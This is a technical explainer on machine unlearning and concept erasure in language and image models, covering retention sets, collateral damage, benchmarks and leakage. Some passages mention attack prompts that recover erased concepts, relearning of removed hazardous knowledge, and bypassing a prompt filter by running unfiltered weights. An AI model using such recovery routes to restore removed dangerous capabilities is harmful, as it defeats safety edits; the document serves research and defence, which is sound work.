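# Removing knowledge from a trained model without a retention set: protecting other capabilities, retention-set bias and relearning

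## The task: removing one thing from a model and keeping the rest

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training data had never included certain material, such as one person's records, a series of novels or dangerous technical knowledge. For image generators, the same kind of work is usually called concept erasure, where a developer changes the model so that it stops producing a given object, artistic style or kind of content. Both use an edit, a deliberate change to the model's weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

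Removing one piece of knowledge from a model usually harms its other capabilities, an effect called collateral damage. The common remedy is to train at the same time on a retention set, a sample of what the model should keep. This set protects what it covers, but protects other capabilities much less reliably, and a suitable one is often hard to find. A growing body of research therefore looks for ways to protect a model without a retention set.

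### Who asks for removals, and why developers edit instead of retraining

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives individuals a "right to be forgotten" and sets a deadline for answering their requests. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who send requests 31 days apart. A company with 30 days to answer each request cannot handle them together, so it has to edit the same model twice. Copyright holders also want their work removed. Authors have sued OpenAI, and programmers have sued GitHub. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) addresses musicians, who want to know whether a trained model can unlearn their music, as AI firms tell them it can.

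Other removals are meant to prevent harm. Developers may want a language model that gives no help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an image generator that produces no sexual images. Image generators have begun to face legal limits. A federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" technology, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

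The exact way to honour a removal request is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers judge edits against the resulting model, called the retrained reference. Retraining a large language model usually costs too much, and *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) describes it as a theoretical ideal. The data is also hard to find, because a model's memory of a single fact may come from many training documents, as *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out. For most open models, outsiders cannot search for these documents at all, because the training corpora are not public.

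Researchers can still build a retrained reference on a small scale. Lee and colleagues took a language model that predated a set of news articles. They trained one copy further on all the articles to create the model to edit. They then trained another copy further on only the articles to be kept, to show how the model would behave after a perfect edit.

The forget set contains examples or prompts that express what the model should lose. The retention set, which many papers call a "retain set", contains separate examples of what the model should keep, used during the edit. It never covers everything the model should keep. Bae and colleagues note that the full remaining training data is far too large to train on again, so developers pick a small subset, typically counterexamples close to the forget set.

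### What the models compute, and why one change moves others

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, written $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. To produce text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. Facts appear in the model as probabilities. For example, after the words "The author of *The Shining* is", the token "Stephen" has a high probability.

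The image generators in this research are usually diffusion models, which predict noise. In training, a program adds random noise to an image step by step, and the model learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. The noise predictor is written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c)$, where $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, in compressed form, and $c$ is the prompt. Most erasure methods are tested on Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model.

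In both kinds of model, the same weights contribute to many outputs rather than storing each fact or object separately, so a change that lowers the probability of one answer also shifts others. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, measured this on Stable Diffusion by generating 200 images per concept before and after an erasure and scoring how well each image matched its prompt. Erasing "nudity" lowered the scores for "women", "men" and "person". Erasing "garbage truck" lowered the scores for "boat", "car" and "bus" but barely changed those for "women".

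Language models show a similar gradient. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on information about invented authors, then erased some of those authors from the models. Answers about the other invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly changed. They call this effect knowledge entanglement.

Removing knowledge can also damage abilities that aren't close to it in meaning. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited a model to remove the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to repeat. The original model answered correctly. When "Challenger" occurred in the training data only in the material to be forgotten, models edited with five of six methods gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The exception was the researchers' own method.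 They conclude from such cases that the examples a developer chooses to keep in effect decide what the model forgets, because a forget set is finite but everything else can't be listed in full.

### The two-part objective

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses, an erasing loss plus $\lambda$ times a retention loss. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retention loss counts. For a language model the starting point is the ordinary training loss on a question $q$ with answer $a$, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability:

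$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

With $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retention set, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\underbrace{-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\ell(x;\theta)}_{\text{erasing loss}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\ell(x;\theta)}_{\text{retention loss}}\Big]$$

Because of the minus sign, the edit makes the answers in the forget set less probable. With $\lambda = 0$, this is plain gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ and call the method Gradient Difference. They also test a variant whose retention loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and edited models' next-token distributions on the retention set. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Gradient Difference trains the model toward the correct answers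 in the retention set, whereas the KL variant keeps it close to the original model's outputs, including its mistakes.

For a diffusion model, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid\tilde c)\big\|_2^2}_{\text{erasing loss}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_r,t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_r)\big\|_2^2}_{\text{retention loss}}\Big]$$

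Here $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $c_e$ the prompt for the unwanted concept, $c_r$ a prompt from the retention set and $\tilde c$ a harmless substitute such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The erasing loss trains the model to respond to "nudity" as the old model responded to the substitute. The retention loss keeps its noise predictions for other prompts where they were. Many methods set a stronger target than the bare substitute. They take the old model's prediction without any prompt, $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)$, and step away from the concept:

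$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big)$$

The factor $\eta$ controls the strength of the erasure.

The erasing loss for diffusion models is a squared distance to a fixed target, so it stops changing the weights once it reaches zero. The loss for language models has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the answer has become improbable, damaging whatever else the weights support.

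### Gradient ascent with nothing to hold it back

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) ran plain gradient ascent on Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, using RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people from language models. The model's score for knowledge of the targets fell from 80.1 to 8.1, but its utility, a composite of tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency, also fell, from 63.5 to 24.5. Adding a retention set to the same ascent raised utility only to 28.0, so a retention term alone does not make up for a bad erasing term.

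Lee and colleagues found the same collapse with news articles and could compare it with a retrained reference model. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with that of the correct ones.

| Model (BBC news articles) | Questions on removed articles | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 |
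| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent plus ordinary loss on a retention set | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Ascent plus KL loss on a retention set | 50.2 | 44.8 |

The retrained reference still scores 33.1 on articles it has never seen, presumably because some of the wording is easy to guess, so a score of zero is a sign of a broken model rather than thorough forgetting. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch (one pass through the forget set) in which utility dropped below the reference's, so ascent took the model from about 55 to zero within a single pass. Of the protected versions, the one using the ordinary loss brought the score on the removed articles close to the reference's but halved the utility. The version using the KL loss kept most of the utility but also most of the unwanted knowledge.

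The damage depends heavily on how much a developer removes at once. Jin and colleagues also applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B Instruct, but to one famous person at a time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, fell only from 65.7 to 64.9. Scores on related facts about other people and works fell more, from 90.7 to 79.0. The removal was only partial, with the score on the target falling from 79.6 to 41.9. When they erased 30 people together, the model began to collapse. Hu and colleagues list a forget set of about 4,000 short biographies covering all 200 people in the benchmark, which probably explains why their result is so much worse.

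### Where protection can come from

The objective can protect other capabilities without a retention set. Methods differ in how much outside data they need, and the sources below are ordered from most data to least.

- A curated retention set. Someone collects examples of what the model should keep, such as the fan encyclopaedia that Lee and colleagues used while erasing the Harry Potter novels. The choice can bias the edited model towards the sample.
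- Statistics computed once from general text. The developer runs ordinary text through the model, stores a summary of the signals inside it (for instance, the directions that the inputs to a layer usually take) and can then discard the text. The edit avoids disturbing those directions.
- Samples or anchors drawn from the model itself. Bui and colleagues search a vocabulary of concepts at each training step for the one whose output the edit has disturbed most, and hold that concept in place.
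- The forget examples alone. A document to be forgotten also contains ordinary grammar and common phrases, and Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, uses those harmless parts as the anchor.
- The weights alone. AEGIS, the method of Li and colleagues, penalises the distance between the new weights and the old ones and needs no examples of what to keep.

Papers use "data-free" and similar labels for several different setups, which makes their claims hard to compare. Li and colleagues use "retention-data-free" and "data-free" for a penalty on the weights, Hu and colleagues use "retain-set-free" for an anchor inside the forget set, and Jin and colleagues use "zero-shot" for a setting in which the developer gets only the target's name and must generate even the forget examples. The most useful common meaning of "retention-data-free" is the narrow one, that the edit uses no separate retention set.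 Such a method may still depend on stored statistics or on text the model has produced.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and filter prompts instead. CURaTE, a system by Bae and colleagues, stores a numerical representation of each removal request, compares every incoming prompt with the stored requests and returns a refusal when the match is close. The model keeps its other knowledge, although the filter refuses some harmless prompts by mistake. The unwanted knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can access it by running the model without the filter.

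### Benchmarks and measures

Four benchmarks for language models supply most of the evidence.

- TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers first train a model on all of them and then erase 2, 10 or 20. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language models.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and tests six things: verbatim copying, knowledge of the content, traces that reveal the data was in the training set, utility, large removals and repeated removals.
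- RWKU names 200 famous people and supplies neither a forget corpus nor a retention corpus. It has 13,131 questions on the targets, more than half of them built as attacks, and 11,379 on neighbouring facts.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts their number at about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, with MMLU as the measure of what remains.

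Hu and colleagues estimate that WMDP's cybersecurity forget set covers only 10 to 15 per cent of its cybersecurity questions, though this is a rough figure extrapolated from five questions they checked by hand. If it is about right, a large drop in the WMDP score reflects a loss of ability in the whole field more than the removal of particular documents.

For image generators, nearly every comparison uses three measures. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, and higher is better. Attack success rate is how often prompts designed to recover the erased concept succeed, and lower is better.

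None of these is informative alone, as the "nudity" experiments in *AEGIS* show. Unedited Stable Diffusion had an FID of 16.7. The erasure method FMN kept the FID at 16.86 but erased almost nothing, as 97.89 per cent of attacks with one standard tool still succeeded. Another method, SalUn, cut that figure to 11.27 per cent, but image quality fell, with the FID doubling to 33.62.

### The order of work

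The developer first chooses how to protect the model's other capabilities, because that choice determines what data to collect and which capabilities the edit will leave unprotected. The developer then edits the model and measures the damage on material the protection did not cover, since a good score on the retention set shows only that training on it worked.

The last step is to try to bring the erased material back with reworded questions, attack prompts and further training. When further training brings it back, this is called relearning, and it can happen even when the new data does not contain the erased material. Skipping this step is risky. In a controlled study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

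## Deciding whether to use a retention set, and the bias its choice introduces

A retention set can keep an edited model usable. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B, an open language model, with and without a retention loss. The model scored 58.1 on MMLU before the edit, 56.6 after the edit with the retention loss, and 26.8 after the edit without it, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four answers.

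A developer who uses a retention set must also choose what goes into it. That choice affects which abilities survive and how much of the knowledge meant to be removed stays in the model.

### How developers choose the examples

Many developers start with neighbours of the target, meaning items they expect the edit to damage. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) distinguish three kinds of neighbour, using J. K. Rowling as an example target.

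- A domain neighbour has the same profession, such as Mark Twain.
- An entity neighbour has a direct connection to the target, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films.
- A syntactic neighbour is a question with the same form as one in the forget set, whatever its subject. If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a syntactic neighbour.

Rules for collecting neighbours can miss obvious ones. Chang and Lee count two people as entity neighbours only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, object that such a two-way rule leaves out Florence when the target is Benedetto Varchi, a historian born there. Varchi's page links to the page on Florence, but that page doesn't link back.

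Other developers use general text. Ling and colleagues took their retention set from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, although they were removing knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. For image generators, developers often use captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. AdvUnlearn, an erasure method, uses COCO captions by default, and the AEGIS paper compares its penalty on the weights with a retention set of this kind.

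### Four faults

A retention set can fail in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

- Poor coverage. Knowledge that the set does not represent gets little or no protection.
- Drift towards the set's domain. The retention loss is a form of training, so it can make the model better at material like the sample, or more inclined to produce it, than the original was.
- Damage moved to unlisted items. To erase one output while holding the listed ones fixed, the optimiser has to change the weights in some other way. Unlisted outputs can then change more than they would have without a retention set.
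- Leakage. If the retention examples have features in common with the forget set, training on them restores part of what the edit is removing. This happens during the edit, whereas relearning comes from later training.

In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example of a retention set with poor coverage. They used gradient ascent with a KL retention loss to erase facts about Isaac Newton. Their retention set covered Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and the original model could correctly state when and where all three were born. After five epochs the model declined to answer about Newton, as intended, and still answered correctly about Aristotle, but it also declined to answer about Hinton. After ten epochs all three answers broke down into repetitions of "Christmas", the day Newton was born.

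Ji and colleagues' own method gives the retention set an easier job. They train a small assistant model to remember the forget documents and to give nearly equal scores to all tokens on other subjects. They then subtract the assistant's scores for the next token, $l_a$, from those of the original model, $l$:

$$l_f = l - \alpha\, l_a$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of forgetting. Where the assistant's scores are flat, subtracting them changes almost nothing. When Ji and colleagues made a model forget 20 authors in TOFU, utility stayed at the original 0.62, whereas gradient ascent with a KL loss reduced it to 0.05. However, the unwanted knowledge stays in the original weights, as it does with a prompt filter.

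### A worked example with two weights

Both moved damage and leakage can occur in a model with only two weights. Let its output be $w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $w=(1,1)$ initially. The developer wants the model to forget the input $(1,0)$ by driving its output from 1 to 0. This requires $w_1=0$ but allows any value of $w_2$. The smallest edit keeps $w_2$ unchanged and gives $w=(0,1)$.

This edit also lowers the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ from 1.4 to 0.8, because that input partly overlaps with the forget input. The input $(0,1)$ has no overlap, so its output stays at 1.

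Suppose the developer puts $(0.6,0.8)$ in the retention set and requires its output to stay at 1.4. Since $w_1$ must be 0, the second weight must satisfy $0.8\,w_2=1.4$, which gives $w=(0,1.75)$. The output for $(0,1)$ then rises from 1 to 1.75, so the retention set has damaged an input that the edit without it left unchanged.

The developer could list both inputs. No choice of weights then meets all the demands, so the optimiser has to compromise. With squared errors and a retention weight of $\lambda$, it minimises

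$$w_1^2+\lambda\big[(0.6w_1+0.8w_2-1.4)^2+(w_2-1)^2\big]$$

The table gives the result for two values of $\lambda$ next to the other edits.

| Edit | Weights | Forget input (1, 0) | Input (0.6, 0.8) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Smallest edit | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Holding (0.6, 0.8) exactly | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| Compromise, λ = 1 | (0.18, 1.24) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
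| Compromise, λ = 10 | (0.69, 1.09) | 0.69 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

With $\lambda=10$, both retained inputs give close to their old outputs, but the forget input has also recovered 69 per cent of its old output, which is leakage. The original weights meet every retention target exactly, so a heavier retention loss moves the solution back towards the unedited model.

Side effects also depend on how close the retention example is to the forget example. Let $f$ and $r$ be a forget input and a retained input, both of length 1, and let $c=f\cdot r$ be their overlap. The smallest change to the weights that erases $f$ and holds $r$ fixed is

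$$\Delta w=-\,(w\cdot f)\,\frac{f-c\,r}{1-c^2}$$

The protected edit has length $|w\cdot f|/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the overlap. In the example, $w\cdot f=1$ and $c=0.6$, so the length is 1.25, compared with 1 for the unprotected edit. An overlap of 0.9 would raise it to 2.3, and 0.99 would raise it to 7.1. Holding a very close neighbour exactly in place therefore takes a large edit, which can do more damage elsewhere.

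Real models have billions of weights, so they usually have more room to meet several demands at once. The example shows how the faults arise, but only experiments can measure how large they are.

### Which neighbours an edit damages

Chang and Lee tested on which neighbouring questions a model's performance drops most when a developer removes its knowledge of particular people. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and a forget set of 150 questions about ten famous people. For comparison, they collected 182 questions about entity neighbours, 150 about domain neighbours and 212 that were syntactic neighbours.

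To find questions of the same form, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with placeholders. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions, $d$, that turn one masked question $s_1'$ into another, $s_2'$:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d(s_1',s_2')}{\max(\text{length of }s_1',\ \text{length of }s_2')}$$

Questions counted as having the same form as the forget set if they scored at least 0.75 against it. The entity and domain questions all scored 0.4 or less, so that the effect of form would not be confused with the effect of subject.

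They compared four erasing losses without any retention set:

- gradient ascent;
- training on "I don't know" answers;
- DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model to prefer such a refusal to the original answer;
- NPO (negative preference optimisation), which lowers the probability of the original answer relative to the unedited model and weakens as that probability falls.

They tuned each one to reach a similar amount of forgetting. The table gives the resulting loss of utility, where utility is the average of four measures of the answers' wording, meaning, probability and factual accuracy.

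| Erasing loss | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −42% | −43% | −51% |
| NPO | −43% | −43% | −52% |
| "I don't know" training | −72% | −74% | −77% |
| DPO | −76% | −70% | −82% |

Performance dropped most on syntactic neighbours under all four losses, though the gap was sometimes only a few points. The gap remained when GPT-4o reworded the questions, so shared wording alone doesn't explain it. A developer who protects only related people would miss this damage.

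Chang and Lee's figures for TOFU, which uses invented authors, don't support the result, although they say TOFU confirms it. Domain neighbours lost more than syntactic ones under three of the four losses (for example, 42 against 35 per cent with gradient ascent), and the two tied under NPO. The TOFU groups had only 34 questions each. Question form is therefore worth covering, but the evidence doesn't show that form generally matters more than subject.

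A further test found heavy damage far from the target's subject. Under gradient ascent, syntactic neighbours about people lost 51 per cent of their utility, while questions of the same form about companies lost 84 per cent. The loss may be greater for companies, but how much greater is uncertain, because the published figures for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

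### How protection for one group harms another

Chang and Lee then used each group of neighbours as a retention set and tested all three. The next table gives their utility scores for gradient ascent with an ordinary retention loss (Gradient Difference). A higher forgetting score means the model lost more of the target knowledge.

| Retention set | Forgetting | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
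|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.300 | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.411 | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| Entity neighbours | 0.667 | 0.432 | 0.459 | 0.287 |
| Domain neighbours | 0.714 | 0.317 | 0.356 | 0.239 |
| Syntactic neighbours | 0.657 | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.535 |

The entity set slightly improved the scores of entity and domain neighbours, but the score of syntactic neighbours fell from 0.375 to 0.287. Stronger erasing can't explain the fall, since the model trained with the entity set forgot less than the one without a retention set. The same thing happened in the two-weight example, where protecting one input changed another.

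The syntactic set raised syntactic neighbours to 0.535 but left entity and domain neighbours scoring slightly lower than with no retention set. The domain set did worst, as even the domain neighbours scored lower than with no retention set. Chang and Lee give no error ranges, so small differences in the table may be noise.

A KL retention loss on the syntactic set did much better, raising the scores of all three groups to 0.481, 0.484 and 0.463 with almost as much forgetting as the unprotected run. But the same loss on the entity set lowered all three, so the choice of examples still mattered. Chang and Lee tried six combinations of retention set and loss with gradient ascent, and five left at least one group scoring lower than with no retention set.

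Retention sets worked better with other erasing losses. With NPO, four of the six combinations improved all three groups, though two did so only slightly. With DPO and an ordinary retention loss, every set improved every group by a wide margin. For example, the syntactic set raised the score on syntactic neighbours from 0.135 to 0.474 and on entity neighbours from 0.171 to 0.347, although the model also forgot somewhat less. The risk that a retention set moves damage elsewhere therefore depends on the erasing loss. The problem was worst with gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound.

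### Mixed sets, sampling and drift

If each kind of neighbour protects mainly itself, a mixture should do better. Bushipaka and colleagues tested this on 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, with 98 questions to forget. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all the material so that it knew the answers. Their pool of 1,801 retention questions had three parts:

- 364 on direct neighbours, such as Florence for Varchi;
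- 1,144 on indirect neighbours, who have the same profession as a target;
- 293 on general knowledge.

They measured utility on 738 separate questions covering all three kinds, on which the model scored 0.73 before the edit.

Utility was higher with indirect neighbours than with direct ones under all three erasing losses tested (Gradient Difference, NPO and DPO). With Gradient Difference and direct neighbours, utility fell below 0.20 for ten of the 20 people. With indirect neighbours it was as high as 0.65, and the model still forgot all 20 targets well. But under Gradient Difference and NPO, the model forgot more with direct neighbours.

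The comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of neighbour, because the indirect set was about three times as large. The indirect set also had an advantage because the test questions included indirect-neighbour questions left over from building it.

A balanced set, with equal numbers of direct and indirect neighbours for each person, did no better overall than sets of a single kind. Bushipaka and colleagues nevertheless recommend diverse sets in their conclusion, and some of their results support this. When they looked at each person separately, utility under NPO and DPO rose from direct to indirect to balanced sets. Utility also stayed close to its original level in runs on the full pool, which contained every kind. Diversity seems to help, but these experiments do not separate its effect from that of having more questions.

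Sampling determines how much of a retention set the model trains on. Many experiments pair each forget example with one retention example per epoch. In TOFU's largest test, with 400 questions to forget and 3,600 to keep, five epochs of such pairing cover at most 2,000 of the questions to keep. A subject in the retention set can therefore still go unprotected if its examples aren't sampled.

Bushipaka and colleagues found that one-to-one pairing preserved utility but hardly erased anything in four epochs. Cycling the forget questions through the whole pool worked much better. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training, since one cycle contains 1,801 pairs and one epoch of one-to-one pairing contains only 98. With DPO, one-to-one pairing reached 0.79 for forgetting and 0.78 for utility after 100 epochs (9,800 pairs).

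They also tried pairing each person only with that person's neighbours. Under DPO, this raised forgetting by a further 12 per cent over ordinary cycling without reducing utility. They suggest that related pairs make the training signal more consistent across batches.

The same study contains a possible sign of drift. With Gradient Difference, accuracy on MMLU rose by about 1.3 per cent after edits with the direct and balanced sets, a rise that Bushipaka and colleagues call unusual. Removing facts should not improve a model's general knowledge, so training on retention questions may have made it better at answering questions. A change this small could have other causes, and the evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for the other three faults.

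Drift is more likely with an ordinary retention loss than with a KL loss. The original model rarely minimizes the ordinary loss, so training on that loss changes the weights from the first step, even if the developer erases nothing. The KL divergence between the original and edited models is zero at the start, and so is its gradient. A KL loss therefore has an effect only after the erasing loss has changed the model, and it then resists that change.

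### How many examples a retention set needs

Adding more text is not always the remedy. Ling and colleagues tested this with RA², which changes a language model's internal signals for hazardous text so that they resemble nearby signals for ordinary text. Its retention loss holds the signals for ordinary text at their old values in a later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_\theta(x,p)-h_{\theta_0}(x,p)\big\|_2^2$$

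Here $h_\theta(x,p)$ is the list of numbers that the layer computes at token position $p$ of text $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights.

The training used 500 retention examples from WikiText, or smaller subsets of them. The total number of times the model saw a retention example stayed the same, so each example in a smaller subset was repeated more often. The second score in the table is accuracy on harmless MMLU questions that follow a question about hazardous knowledge.

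| Distinct examples | MMLU | MMLU questions after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56 | 41.77 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 44.19 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 52.04 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 50.11 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 51.82 |

Twenty-five retention examples preserved MMLU scores about as well as 500. One likely reason is that the loss applies at every token, so even a few articles constrain the model at thousands of points. The lowest score came from 250 examples, which suggests that which examples are chosen can matter more than how many. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this dip of almost four points, since MMLU varied by only about 0.06 points across ten runs of the full method in a separate experiment.

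The higher scores in the last column are hard to interpret because Ling and colleagues do not report how much hazardous knowledge each model lost. In their other experiments, models that forgot less scored higher on MMLU, so the models trained with smaller subsets may have forgotten less. MMLU is also a broad test, so the result doesn't show that 25 articles would protect knowledge closely related to the target.

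The weight of the retention loss had a clearer effect. When Ling and colleagues cut it from 260 to 80, accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0 to 29.3, but MMLU fell only from 56.6 to 55.3, so a developer who measured only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

### Leakage during the edit

General text has little in common with most targets, so it carries a low risk of leakage. Close neighbours of the target carry a higher risk, as an experiment on image generators illustrates. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a test of the side effects of concept erasure. They erased concepts such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion and examined the effect on images of similar animals. They compared the original model, an edit without a retention set, and edits whose retention sets contained either unrelated concepts or look-alikes.

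When Amara and colleagues erased an animal concept without a retention set, images of similar animals became much worse. Adding unrelated concepts such as "house", "elephant" and "boat" to the retention set did not prevent this. Adding look-alikes such as "tiger" and "panther" helped, although the images remained worse than before the edit. But as they added more look-alikes, the erased concept gradually reappeared in the images.

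So the most useful retention examples were also the riskiest. Cats and tigers share many visual features, so training the model to keep drawing tigers probably preserves much of what it needs to draw a cat. The two-weight model behaves the same way when a retained input overlaps with the forget input. Amara and colleagues show with sample images that this leakage can happen, but they do not measure how often the erased concept returned.

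They also tried naming a broader concept as a reference point for the edit, such as "Post-Impressionism" when erasing Van Gogh. This did not consistently improve images of other concepts.

Erased knowledge can also return when later edits remove other knowledge. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to remove biology, then chemistry, then physics from Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on biology questions fell from 0.640 to 0.363 after the first edit. It rose to 0.411 after they removed chemistry and to 0.447 after they removed physics, a recovery of about 30 per cent of the original drop.

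Wu and colleagues attribute this to the erasing losses. In most layers, the gradient for removing chemistry opposed the gradient for removing biology, so the second edit partly reversed the first. Changing the retention set might not solve this. A developer who sees erased material return should therefore repeat the edit without the retention set before concluding that the set caused it.

### When to use one

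A retention set makes most sense when the developer can name the close neighbours in advance. For example, someone removing a public figure from a language model can list the person's colleagues, employers and home town, and add questions of the same form about unrelated subjects. Chang and Lee's results with DPO and Amara and colleagues' results with look-alikes suggest that such examples can protect the knowledge they cover. If drift is a concern, a KL loss is the safer starting point. An erasing loss with a lower bound leaves less damage to repair.

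The case for a retention set is weaker when the developer cannot say what lies near the target, as with a broad field such as hazardous biology. Using general text may preserve broad test scores but fail to protect the model's answers to harmless questions close to the removed material. A retention set is also a poor choice when the neighbours are almost inseparable from the target, because protecting them either requires a large edit or preserves the material meant to be erased. Some developers also no longer have the right to use the original data.

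Unlearning can work well without a retention set. Hu and colleagues report that SHRED, which uses only the forget examples, balances forgetting and utility better across four benchmarks than methods that depend on a retention set.

Whatever the choice, the tests for damage should include at least one whole category of neighbours that is absent from training, since any damage that has moved would appear there first. They should also compare the edited model with one edited without a retention set, as Chang and Lee did, because comparing it only with the original model would hide any harm the retention set has caused.

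### Screening for overlap with the forget set

A developer can start screening the retention set by searching its text for the target's name, copies and paraphrases of the forget documents, and other passages that state the same facts. For example, a fan encyclopaedia used to protect general knowledge of Harry Potter may repeat passages from the novels.

Text searches miss overlap inside the model, which gradients can help detect. Let $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$ be the average gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget set and the retention set. A small step of gradient ascent, of size $\eta$, changes the retention loss by approximately

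$$\eta\,\bar g_r\cdot\bar g_f$$

If this product is positive, erasing the forget set worsens performance on the retention set, and training on the retention set counteracts the erasure. Researchers call this gradient conflict.

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, calculate the conflict for each forget example separately. The score for example $i$, with gradient $g_i$, is $a_i=\bar g_r\cdot g_i$. They then give each of the $n_f$ forget examples a weight in the erasing loss:

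$$\omega_i=n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

Examples with more conflict get a smaller weight, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. On TOFU, with a tenth of the data to forget, this weighting raised NPO's score for wording on the retained questions from 78.5 to 89.3 and left the amount of forgetting about the same.

Screening of this kind does not need the full retention set. The score was 87.2 with a random 20 per cent of the set and 86.1 with questions invented by GPT-4. But Niu and colleagues used these substitutes only to calculate the weights, and still ran the edit on the full data.

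Another approach is to screen the retention examples themselves. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start from a few examples of the unwanted behaviour and calculate their average gradient, $g_f$. They set aside the training examples whose gradients are most similar to it and draw the forget set from them. For every remaining example, with gradient $g_x$, they remove the part that points in the forget direction:

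$$g_x^{\perp}=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f$$

GRACE clusters the examples by what is left and picks representatives from each cluster, which keeps a common type of text from dominating the set. It generally preserved more utility than earlier gradient-based selection, with similar forgetting, across two subject areas, two model families and four erasing methods.

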